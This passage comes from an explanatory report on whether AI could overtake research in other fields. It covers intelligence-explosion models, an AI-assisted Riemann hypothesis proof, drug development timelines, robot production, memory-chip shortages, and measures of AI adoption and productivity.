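In the first case, each doubling is 1.19 times faster than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 38 months. In the second case, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last, but software still becomes a thousand times better in seven years.

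The first series cannot run to its end, because every task requires some minimum amount of computation, so r must eventually fall below one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a limit that would probably apply earlier. Developers have to build each new system before it can help with the next one, and progress can reach infinity on a fixed date only if the time this takes shrinks towards zero. Large training runs currently take three months or more. In the example, the doubling time falls to three months after about a year and a half, when software is only 16 times better than at the start.

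Developers could postpone this limit by improving a model without retraining it from scratch, or by making training faster. Even with a fixed delay, each new system could be a larger improvement than the last. The limit therefore rules out the infinite result but allows an acceleration large enough to overtake a lot of research.

### Is the return above one?

The most cited estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill compared past efficiency gains in three subfields of AI with growth in the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent ranges are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three ranges include values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

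Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and calculate that progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of AI taking over all AI research.

A λ above one is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually expect some duplicated work. If λ were one and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years instead. That difference hardly matters, but the odd value suggests that counts of published authors are a poor measure of research effort. Many people who improve leading models publish little, and ideas also come from neighbouring fields.

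A more important problem is that compute grew rapidly during the period these estimates cover. Some algorithms work much better in large training runs, so part of the apparent gain from new ideas may have come from more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations, then a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had tested them at the 2025 scale, they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient.

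Davidson concludes that the bias is small because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. With the invented numbers, however, r falls by about a quarter. The same reduction would lower Chan and colleagues' average from about 1.4 to 1.05, barely above the point where the loop fades.

Other omissions may make the estimates too low. The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining, which contributed a lot to the progress between GPT-4o and o3. They also treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, though a brilliant scientist can solve problems that many mediocre ones cannot.

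### Compute, data and the tasks left to people

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and steps that take a long time.

Compute could be the most serious obstacle. If a useful experiment needs 1 percent of the compute of the largest training run, and a company uses as much compute on experiments as on that run, it can run a hundred experiments, whether it has a thousand AI researchers or a billion. Better algorithms would not relieve the shortage if the experiments had to grow along with the models. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which Whitfill and Cheryl Wu find that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion under those conditions.

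Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers already predict the results of large runs from very small ones, and a better theory of training might let them do so more often. But Patel and Han found unusually low gains in their small runs, a reminder that small tests can miss improvements that matter only at full size.

Data may become scarce too, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support today's pace beyond 2028. But in mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own successful attempts. The same method can work in AI research, because an agent can change a training program and see whether the result improves.

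The tasks that people still do are easier to observe. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a few percent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

The second figure is more informative, because writing code is only one part of research. But weak links limit a single company too. If AI does 26 percent of the work without taking any staff time and people must still do the rest, the same staff can finish only about 1.35 times as many projects.

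*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) addresses this problem with a model of the whole economy in which research in one field helps research in others. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion despite the bottlenecks. The remaining human tasks limit progress less and less if AI takes them over quickly enough. This result would not apply if a few essential tasks stayed out of AI's reach for decades, and there are no data on which tasks those might be.

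*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. In the simpler models, enough first-year computer science students could always replace one outstanding AI researcher, which Tadepalli considers implausible. Improving only efficiency gives companies more and more AI researchers limited to the same tasks, while improving only capability spreads a fixed amount of compute over more and more tasks.

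An explosion therefore needs a return above one on each. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22), based mainly on the growth in METR's time horizon, and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that draw values from these ranges, an explosion occurs 49 percent of the time. The figure is near 50 percent mostly because nobody knows how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

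The paper makes evidence about efficiency seem more important than the most striking AI news, which is about capability, such as completing longer tasks and solving harder problems. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the true chance of an explosion without more chips could be lower than 49 percent.

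A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loop does not yet sustain itself. It would if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Based on how much faster engineers say they work, the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been around 9 percent per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. At that rate, a model ten points better would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold gain needed. Ho and Whitfill's higher numbers do not contradict this estimate, because they describe what would happen after AI had taken over all the research.

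### From better AI to obsolescence elsewhere

A feedback loop in which AI helps companies build better AI would not automatically make other technologies obsolete. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training more efficient, from the broad ones that other work requires. AI could become extremely good at the narrow ones without improving as much at the broad ones. A company might then train models at a thousandth of the cost, while an engineer designing a railway bridge would benefit only from cheaper software.

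Ord also points out that most of the equations describe a rapidly growing quantity of AI labour. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion because the systems need not become more intelligent. More labour could still make many research projects obsolete, especially those that are unfinished only because too few people are available to work on them. It would help less with a project that requires an idea no available system can produce.

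If the loop produced broadly superhuman systems, Chan and colleagues think new medicines and manufacturing methods could arrive years or decades sooner. But they also accept that such systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and projects need special materials and official approval. The projects most likely to be overtaken are those an AI company could finish on its own computers, as with the Navier–Stokes problem. An existing steelworks is less exposed, because a competitor would still have to build a plant.

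AI can also make research obsolete without a feedback loop. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running a given AI task keeps falling fourfold a year, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and less than $1,000 in ten. A single university department could then afford work that only the richest companies can afford now, before a fifteen-year project begun today had ended. This requires no AI more capable than today's best, although it assumes that prices keep falling for another decade. A feedback loop is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to overtake other research, but it could make this happen much sooner and to many more projects.

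### Signs that the loop has started

The clearest sign that AI progress is feeding on itself would be efficiency on a fixed set of tasks doubling in less and less time while a company's compute and staff grew no faster than before. One short doubling would not be enough evidence, because a backlog of ideas or a new training method could also produce it. Several in a row, at more than one company, would be hard to explain any other way.

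Measuring automation would help identify the cause. Companies could record what share of each new model's improvements came from AI, which is more informative than the share of code AI wrote. Cunningham and colleagues also want them to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI agents. Those figures would show whether AI labour was replacing human researchers or merely adding to a queue for computing time.

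A company could test how much compute limits AI research by giving similar research teams the same AI agents but different amounts of compute, then comparing how much each team improved a model. If the teams with little compute did nearly as well, the loop of AI improving AI could probably continue without new data centres. If they fell far behind, AI progress would depend on how quickly people could build data centres and power stations. So far, AI companies have published too little for outsiders to tell which is true.

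## Whether other fields are limited by thinking or by experiments and factories

AI researchers can test most of their ideas on a computer. A drug company has to test its ideas on patients, and a steelmaker has to build a furnace. Abundant AI could overtake the people working in a field within a few years if progress there is limited mainly by ideas, but it helps less if progress is limited by trials, measurements, materials or permits.

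As long as the experiments stay the same, Amdahl's law applies to a project's time just as it does to output. If thinking takes 40 percent of the time and AI makes it instant, the project finishes only about 1.7 times as fast. But better thinking may also make some experiments unnecessary, and much of the disagreement is about how many.

| Field | What shows whether an idea works | Typical wait |
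|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer checks every step of a proof | Hours to days |
| Batteries | Engineers build cells, then charge and drain them until they wear out | Months to years |
| Medicines | Volunteers take the drug in three rounds of trials | Six to seven years |
| Particle physics | Physicists build a more powerful collider | 14 years for the Large Hadron Collider |

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the largest speed-ups at the top of this list and the smallest at the bottom.

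### Proofs that a computer can check

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. Until November 2026 it was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof discovered with the company's AI, Claude. The work took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026). In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

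Few people expected a proof so soon. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Skilled forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that another would be solved before the end of the year.

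The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the day after its release, although nobody could read that much in a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard version of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs checked the steps. Two of those programs come with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. Mathematicians could therefore know that the proof was correct without trusting Anthropic or understanding the proof.

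Automatic checking also helps AI find proofs, both in training and afterwards, when a team can run thousands of agents on one problem and keep the one proof that passes. Someone who asks AI for a business strategy has no such check and may wait years to learn whether the advice was good. Kai Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, the Riemann proof is weak evidence of how soon AI will do well at open-ended work.

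Theoretical computer science had a similar surprise in October. 3SUM is the old problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the known methods took about n² steps. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which took about n³ steps for n points. Many researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

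The result won't make navigation apps noticeably faster. For a list of a million numbers, the smaller exponent saves about 1 percent of the steps, and saving half would take a list of about 10^376 numbers. The result matters because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard. One earlier paper showed that comparing two tree-shaped structures takes about n³ steps unless someone finds a faster way to compute shortest paths. That paper is still correct, but it no longer gives a reason to think that a faster comparison is impossible. AI has made some human research less valuable without replacing any technology that people use.

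### Obsolete or changed?

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, asked early-career mathematicians how AI had affected their plans. They received 268 answers from nearly 60 institutions, almost all before 6 October, well before the Riemann proof. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero 2026) reports that about 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9 percent said it had risen. Some 77 percent felt less motivated to do research, and 76 percent thought they would find it harder to get a tenured job. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents would feel "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy".

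Many of them use AI anyway. DeepTech reports that about 17 percent of respondents spend $200 a month of their own money on the most expensive ChatGPT plan, mostly because they fear falling behind. The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Respondents who said they may leave their careers also may not do so.

The clearest example of someone being overtaken is Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent Italian mathematician who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for nearly twelve years. He had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. After the announcement, he had to release the draft unfinished. Mathematicians were still checking it in late November. Even if it is correct, it will probably bring him less recognition than a first proof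 would have.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that AI will redirect mathematicians rather than make them obsolete. They accept that language models can produce a decent result within an hour, sometimes with no human help. But they think the purpose of mathematics is to increase human understanding as well as the number of theorems, so people will still have to choose questions, interpret results and teach. They also point out that universities change slowly and that donors have funded some posts specifically for mathematics.

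The arguments about universities and donors show only that some mathematicians will keep their jobs, and they could do that without contributing anything important to new mathematics. The argument about understanding is stronger, and the Riemann proof supports it, because a computer confirmed the proof before any person could explain it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide for human readers written with the help of three AI systems, was ready two days after the announcement. It still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove. But AI may soon help with explanation too. By 25 November there was a version of the Lean proof with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

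Mathematicians disagree about what AI will mean for their field. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that human expertise in mathematics might be lost entirely, though he considers this unlikely. An Understanding AI reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* and found many optimistic. Alpöge likewise calls the progress "one dawn across science of something far greater" in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

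The evidence so far best fits the view that AI is overtaking many research projects in mathematics while the profession survives. If the trend of 2026 continues, people may soon make few of the decisive steps in new proofs. That would make human invention in mathematics obsolete in the most far-reaching sense. Mathematics departments could still last for decades afterward, much as chess clubs have survived since computers overtook human players.

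### Diagnosis is faster than treatment

Diagnosis is closer to mathematics than most medical work is, because doctors can often check a diagnosis against what they later learn was wrong with the patient. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

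The emergency cases matter more, since few patients have the kind of illness that gets written up in a medical journal. The physicians were generalists, so specialists might have done better on the hard cases. The simulated cases also left out the time it takes to scan a real patient and get test results, which can be a week. The study shows that AI is very good at diagnostic reasoning. This could save many lives with existing treatments, but it doesn't provide a cure for diseases that lack one, such as dementia.

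New treatments take much longer. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimated how long a typical drug spends at each stage. The last column below is a rough guess at how much time would remain if AI did all the thinking instantly, including designing the molecule, planning the trials, analysing the results and reading the application for approval.

| Stage | Typical duration | If all thinking is instant |
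|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Animal tests | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase 1 trial: safety in a small group of volunteers | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| Phase 2 trial: first signs of benefit in patients | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| Phase 3 trial: benefit and side effects in a large group | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| Application and official review | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
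| **Total** | **13.5 years** | **8 years** |

Instant thinking would save five and a half years, or about 41 percent. Even if perfect simulations also replaced all the laboratory work and animal tests, the trials and review would still take five and a half years. At that pace, the 5 to 10 years in which Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of medical progress would allow only one generation of drugs, or two at most, but researchers often need to see how one generation fails before they can design a better one. Drugs already in trials are also unlikely to be overtaken. One that enters phase 2 today has six and a half years left even at the old speed, so it would reach patients before a rival that AI began designing today.

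The Covid-19 vaccines are good evidence for both sides. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it in December. Faster thinking could have saved almost none of those eleven months. But the process took eleven months rather than eight years because companies overlapped the trial phases, governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and so many people were catching the virus that the trials produced results quickly. A trial of a dementia drug cannot produce results as quickly, because the disease develops slowly.

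AI could do more to increase the number of successful drugs than to speed up the development of each one. Paul and colleagues estimate that only about 12 percent of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. If AI chose candidates so well that half of them succeeded, the same trials would produce about four times as many medicines. Testing drugs in parallel also helps. If ten drugs each have an independent 12 percent chance of working, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one works, and testing all ten takes no longer than testing one. But it requires ten times as many patients, which rules it out for many rare diseases.

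*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that AI has so far sped up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, rather than the most original ones, and at firms with enough expertise to discard false leads. Across the natural sciences, researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, but the range of topics has narrowed by nearly 5 percent. One likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data is plentiful. Some of the difference in output may arise because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner.

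### Can better models replace experiments?

In Arab News, Frey argues that faster drug discovery does not improve anyone's life until a drug has got through trials, manufacturing and approval, and that people will move to whichever of these steps AI cannot do. Frey also objects to the idea of a "last invention" even where only thinking matters, because people would stop inventing only if AI did better than people using AI. Frey gives the example of the board game Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, but researchers showed in 2023 that an amateur could reliably beat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions.

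The Go example is a good reason to keep people checking machines' work, especially where a rare mistake could kill someone. It is a weaker reason to expect people to remain inventors, because finding a flaw in a machine takes much less skill than matching its best work.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that medicine lacks the kind of data companies used to train their AI models. Those models learned from billions of examples of text and images, but nobody has a comparable record of how human bodies work down to the level of molecules, and privacy laws would make one hard to collect. Chatbots also improved because people could judge an answer in seconds. The harm from a drug may take decades to appear, and no amount of intelligence would let a company observe it sooner.

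People on the fast side reply that AI could gather its own data by running enormous numbers of tests on human tissue in the laboratory and on short-lived animals, such as genetically altered zebrafish that develop cancer within a few weeks. The simulations that MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind include models of how the body absorbs and clears a drug. In fields that still need experiments, they expect AI to direct human workers to run many more of them in parallel, and robots to take over later. Miller doubts the simulations, because biology has no simple laws like those that let physicists calculate planetary orbits.

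AlphaFold supports both Miller and the reply. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, so in that case the data had to come first. Once the data existed, AlphaFold overtook laboratory work, but basic research also increased on proteins whose structure had previously been unknown, according to research that Bazzichi and colleagues cite. In medicine, it is still unclear how much new data a model of the whole body would need, and whether tissue samples and fish can supply it. Until somebody has compared such a model's predictions with the results of many trials, regulators will have little reason to accept the model in place of a trial.

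### Robots that build robots

Clinical trials take years partly because diseases develop slowly, while factories take years to build because skilled workers, machines and materials are scarce. AI that controlled robots might make all three less scarce, which is the basis of the argument for an industrial explosion.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed version. Binder assumes that AI can do any thinking work that people do, at a competitive cost, and that no other new technology appears. Binder argues that such an AI could also control robots, because some remote work already requires the same skill at judging space and movement. A $30,000 robot that did $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That calculation leaves out repairs, electricity and the cost of running the AI, but the robot would still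 be a bargain even if it took a year to pay for itself.

To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses government tables showing what each of 402 American industries buys from the others and which machines and buildings it owns. If robots did all the work and the economy used all its output to build more of itself, physical output would double roughly every year. With construction time included, doubling would take well under two years.

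Most of this speed comes from reinvestment. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and extra factories would have nobody to staff them. An automated economy that can copy itself in a year doubles in a year if it reinvests everything. If it reinvests half, it grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in about 20 months, which matches Binder's figure. If it reinvests a fifth, doubling takes nearly four years. So a fully automated economy might grow much more slowly than Binder's figure if its owners preferred to consume more of its output.

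The method has a good record. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, predicted how much steel America would need in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the economy still worked in much the same way in 1950, whereas Binder applies tables from 2017 to factories without people. The tables cover only what firms buy, so they leave out workers' knowledge. Frey points out that delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to Henry Ford's factories because they could not learn how to run one from blueprints. AI would have to acquire such knowledge at least once, probably by trial and error, but could then copy it to every other factory.

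Binder's answer to the weak-link objection assumes that displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. Then, if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Natural resources seem a smaller problem. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that also avoided coal and gas would take closer to two years to double.

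Even on these assumptions, the explosion would start slowly, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. Binder estimates that the economy's total output would take several years to double after suitable AI arrived. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The owners of a steelworks or a car plant would therefore have several years' warning, and their machines might rise in value at first as investors competed for them.

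### Robotics in late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced the model Gemini Robotics 2.5. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success. This is a real factory job, but a robot that handled one part a minute and failed 4 percent of the time would make a mistake about every 25 minutes, so somebody would have to stay nearby.

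General-purpose language models can also control robots. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is some evidence for Binder's claim that AI good enough for office work could also run machines. But a simulation is easier than a real workshop, because nothing in it wears out or gets dirty.

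Making the robots is a separate problem. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, so the trend may not last. Companies made about 570,000 robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, but production of these was doubling only every eight years.

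Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Each robot needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if every reducer went into humanoids, the world makes enough of the scarcest types for only about 500,000 robots a year. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. History suggests there is a limit to how much urgency can speed this up. During the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, despite enormous government spending.

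Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create almost unlimited demand. By the end of 2030, they think, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. Ten million robots working around the clock would work as many hours as roughly 40 million people, or a little over 1 percent of the world's workforce. The estimate leaves out robots that build robots, which could speed up production considerably after the first few million. Even so, it suggests that robots are unlikely to replace much of the world's manual work before the 2030s.

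### The shortage of memory chips

AI has already run into a physical limit that more thinking has not removed, which is the supply of memory chips. Data centres need so many that prices have risen for everyone else. According to a December 2026 forecast by the market researcher IDC, reported by Android Authority, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent. It expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

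Binder predicts the same thing on a larger scale for the start of an industrial explosion, when investors in robots would outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers. Memory production is harder to expand than production of most robot parts. Denain and Rivière note that reducers need micrometre-scale precision and can be made without clean rooms, whereas chips need nanometre-scale precision. A new memory factory takes years to build and equip, and the robots will need chips too.

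The memory shortage may ease as new factories open or as AI companies learn to manage with less. Nobody has yet invented anything that would make phones obsolete, but AI companies are driving cheap ones off the market by outbidding phone makers for parts.

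## How fast AI is being adopted and what it has displaced so far

Heavy spending on AI is poor evidence of heavy use, because AI companies can outbid phone makers for memory chips long before their own customers get much work done with AI. People also often confuse several measures of use: how many people have tried AI, how many firms use it, the hours people spend using it or the tasks they do with it, and the extra output they get from it. In late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, but the extra output is still hard to detect.

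### Counting users and firms

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. ChatGPT had a little over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, PPC Land reported. Adding these totals together would double-count the many people who use both products. The totals also have different thresholds. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user, but in most weeks not as a weekly one. Neither total measures how much people use AI, so someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who runs a business with it.

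The best data on AI use by firms comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and gets about 20,000 answers. From September 2023, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent to about 10 percent by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18 percent. The new question covers uses that the old one could miss, such as a bakery writing its advertisements with AI.

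The growth since then is real, because the survey question stayed the same for almost a year. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3 percent of firms used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts the share at 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. The bureau has since reworded the question again, so the next figures may not be comparable.

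Other surveys show much higher adoption rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the census with a quarterly survey of individuals and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives.

| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
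| Survey of individuals, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of individuals, November 2025 | Workers who used it every day in the past week | 12% |
| Survey of executives, November 2025 | Workers whose employer uses large language models | 54% |
| Survey of executives, November 2025 | Workers whose employer uses any kind of AI | 78% |

Part of the gap arises because the adoption rates measure different things. If a town has nine shops with 10 employees each and one factory with 110, and only the factory uses AI, then 10 percent of firms use AI but 55 percent of workers have an employer that uses it. If a fifth of the factory's staff use it themselves, 11 percent of the town's workers use AI. Employment is also concentrated in large firms in the United States, where firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all firms but employ 56 percent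 of workers.

Allen thinks such differences in sampling and weighting explain much of the gap between the census figures and the executives' figures. Later census data suggest that weighting alone explains less than a quarter of it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when the answers are weighted by employment. The executives' figure for the same period was 78 percent.

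The rest probably comes from who answers and how they understand the question. The Census Bureau originally worded its question to capture significant use, and some respondents may still not count a colleague who occasionally consults a chatbot. About a tenth of respondents say they do not know whether their firm uses AI. Executives know more, but they may feel pressure to present their company as modern. The bureau's survey is the best guide to how many American businesses use AI. The 78 percent figure is closer to an upper limit on how many people have AI available at work.

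### Few hours and small gains

Most of this use is light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey found that 69 percent of firms use AI and that more than two thirds of executives use it regularly, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average. In the Atlanta survey, according to Allen, 35 percent of respondents used it for up to an hour a week and 29 percent for one to five hours.

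An hour and a half is just under 4 percent of a 40-hour week. As a rough estimate, total output would rise by about 0.6 percent if every worker used AI that much and got 15 percent more done during that time. Spread over the three years since firms began using chatbots, that is less than 0.2 percent a year, too little to see amid the economy's normal variation.

Consistent with this, nine in ten of the executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

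However, hours of use are becoming a worse measure, because a person who spends five minutes instructing an agent that then works all night adds only five minutes to the total. Allen suggests studying how many tokens customers buy and at what price, mainly to judge whether investment in AI can last. The same data would help show how much work agents do unattended.

Carollo and colleagues, whose analysis mostly dates from June 2026, find that AI has had only small effects on economy-wide productivity. They accept that American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but find that most of the rise began before generative AI spread. They still think large and persistent gains are likely later.

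*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares sectors by how many of their tasks AI can help with. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, than in groups such as construction and transport. But the faster growth is probably not due to AI, because the trends in all the groups have changed little over time. If AI were already raising productivity much, growth should have sped up more in the industries that use it most than in the rest.

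Controlled studies do find gains on particular tasks. In a 2025 study, customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, the figure used in the calculation above. Soto and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks elsewhere in a firm, such as slow testing or approval, may limit how much such gains raise the firm's overall productivity.

Official statistics could also miss some of the gain. Economists often infer a service business's output from its revenue. If a law firm uses AI to prepare the same contracts at half the price, its revenue falls, and its output appears to fall too unless statisticians account for the lower price. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, notes that the national accounts have no separate line for AI. In its main model, AI raises productivity,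 but the result is weaker under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. Measurement errors could hide a gain of half a percent.

### Data centres and prices

The effects of building AI are much easier to see than the effects of using it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, or about 1.3 percent of American GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). This is only a rough measure of AI spending because it includes other projects, such as warehouses, and leaves out data centres the companies lease.

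Carollo and colleagues expect the spending to rise further as construction begins on many announced data centres. They also find that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. The boom has raised the prices of memory chips and other parts, and software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features. Together these increases have pushed up overall inflation.

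The boom adds less to GDP than to investment, because much of the equipment is imported. When an American company buys an imported server for $30,000, investment rises by $30,000 and net exports fall by the same amount, so GDP does not change. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending still contributed meaningfully to growth between the start of 2025 and early 2026, although imports cancelled much of the effect in some quarters.

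Investment on this scale is a sign that investors expect heavy use of AI. Nineteenth-century railway investors expected heavy use of railways too, and some of them were wrong.

### Call centres

Call centres are likely to be among the first workplaces where AI replaces people, because the work consists of conversations that employers already record, and customers can often tell within minutes whether they got an answer.

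*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, reports that global call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries.

In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved together with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, other office work has kept growing while call-centre employment has stalled or fallen, which a weak world economy does not explain well. This comparison is the best evidence that AI is part of the cause, but it cannot rule out causes specific to call centres. Customers also do more for themselves in ordinary apps and websites, and companies may have hired too many agents when online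 shopping boomed during the pandemic.

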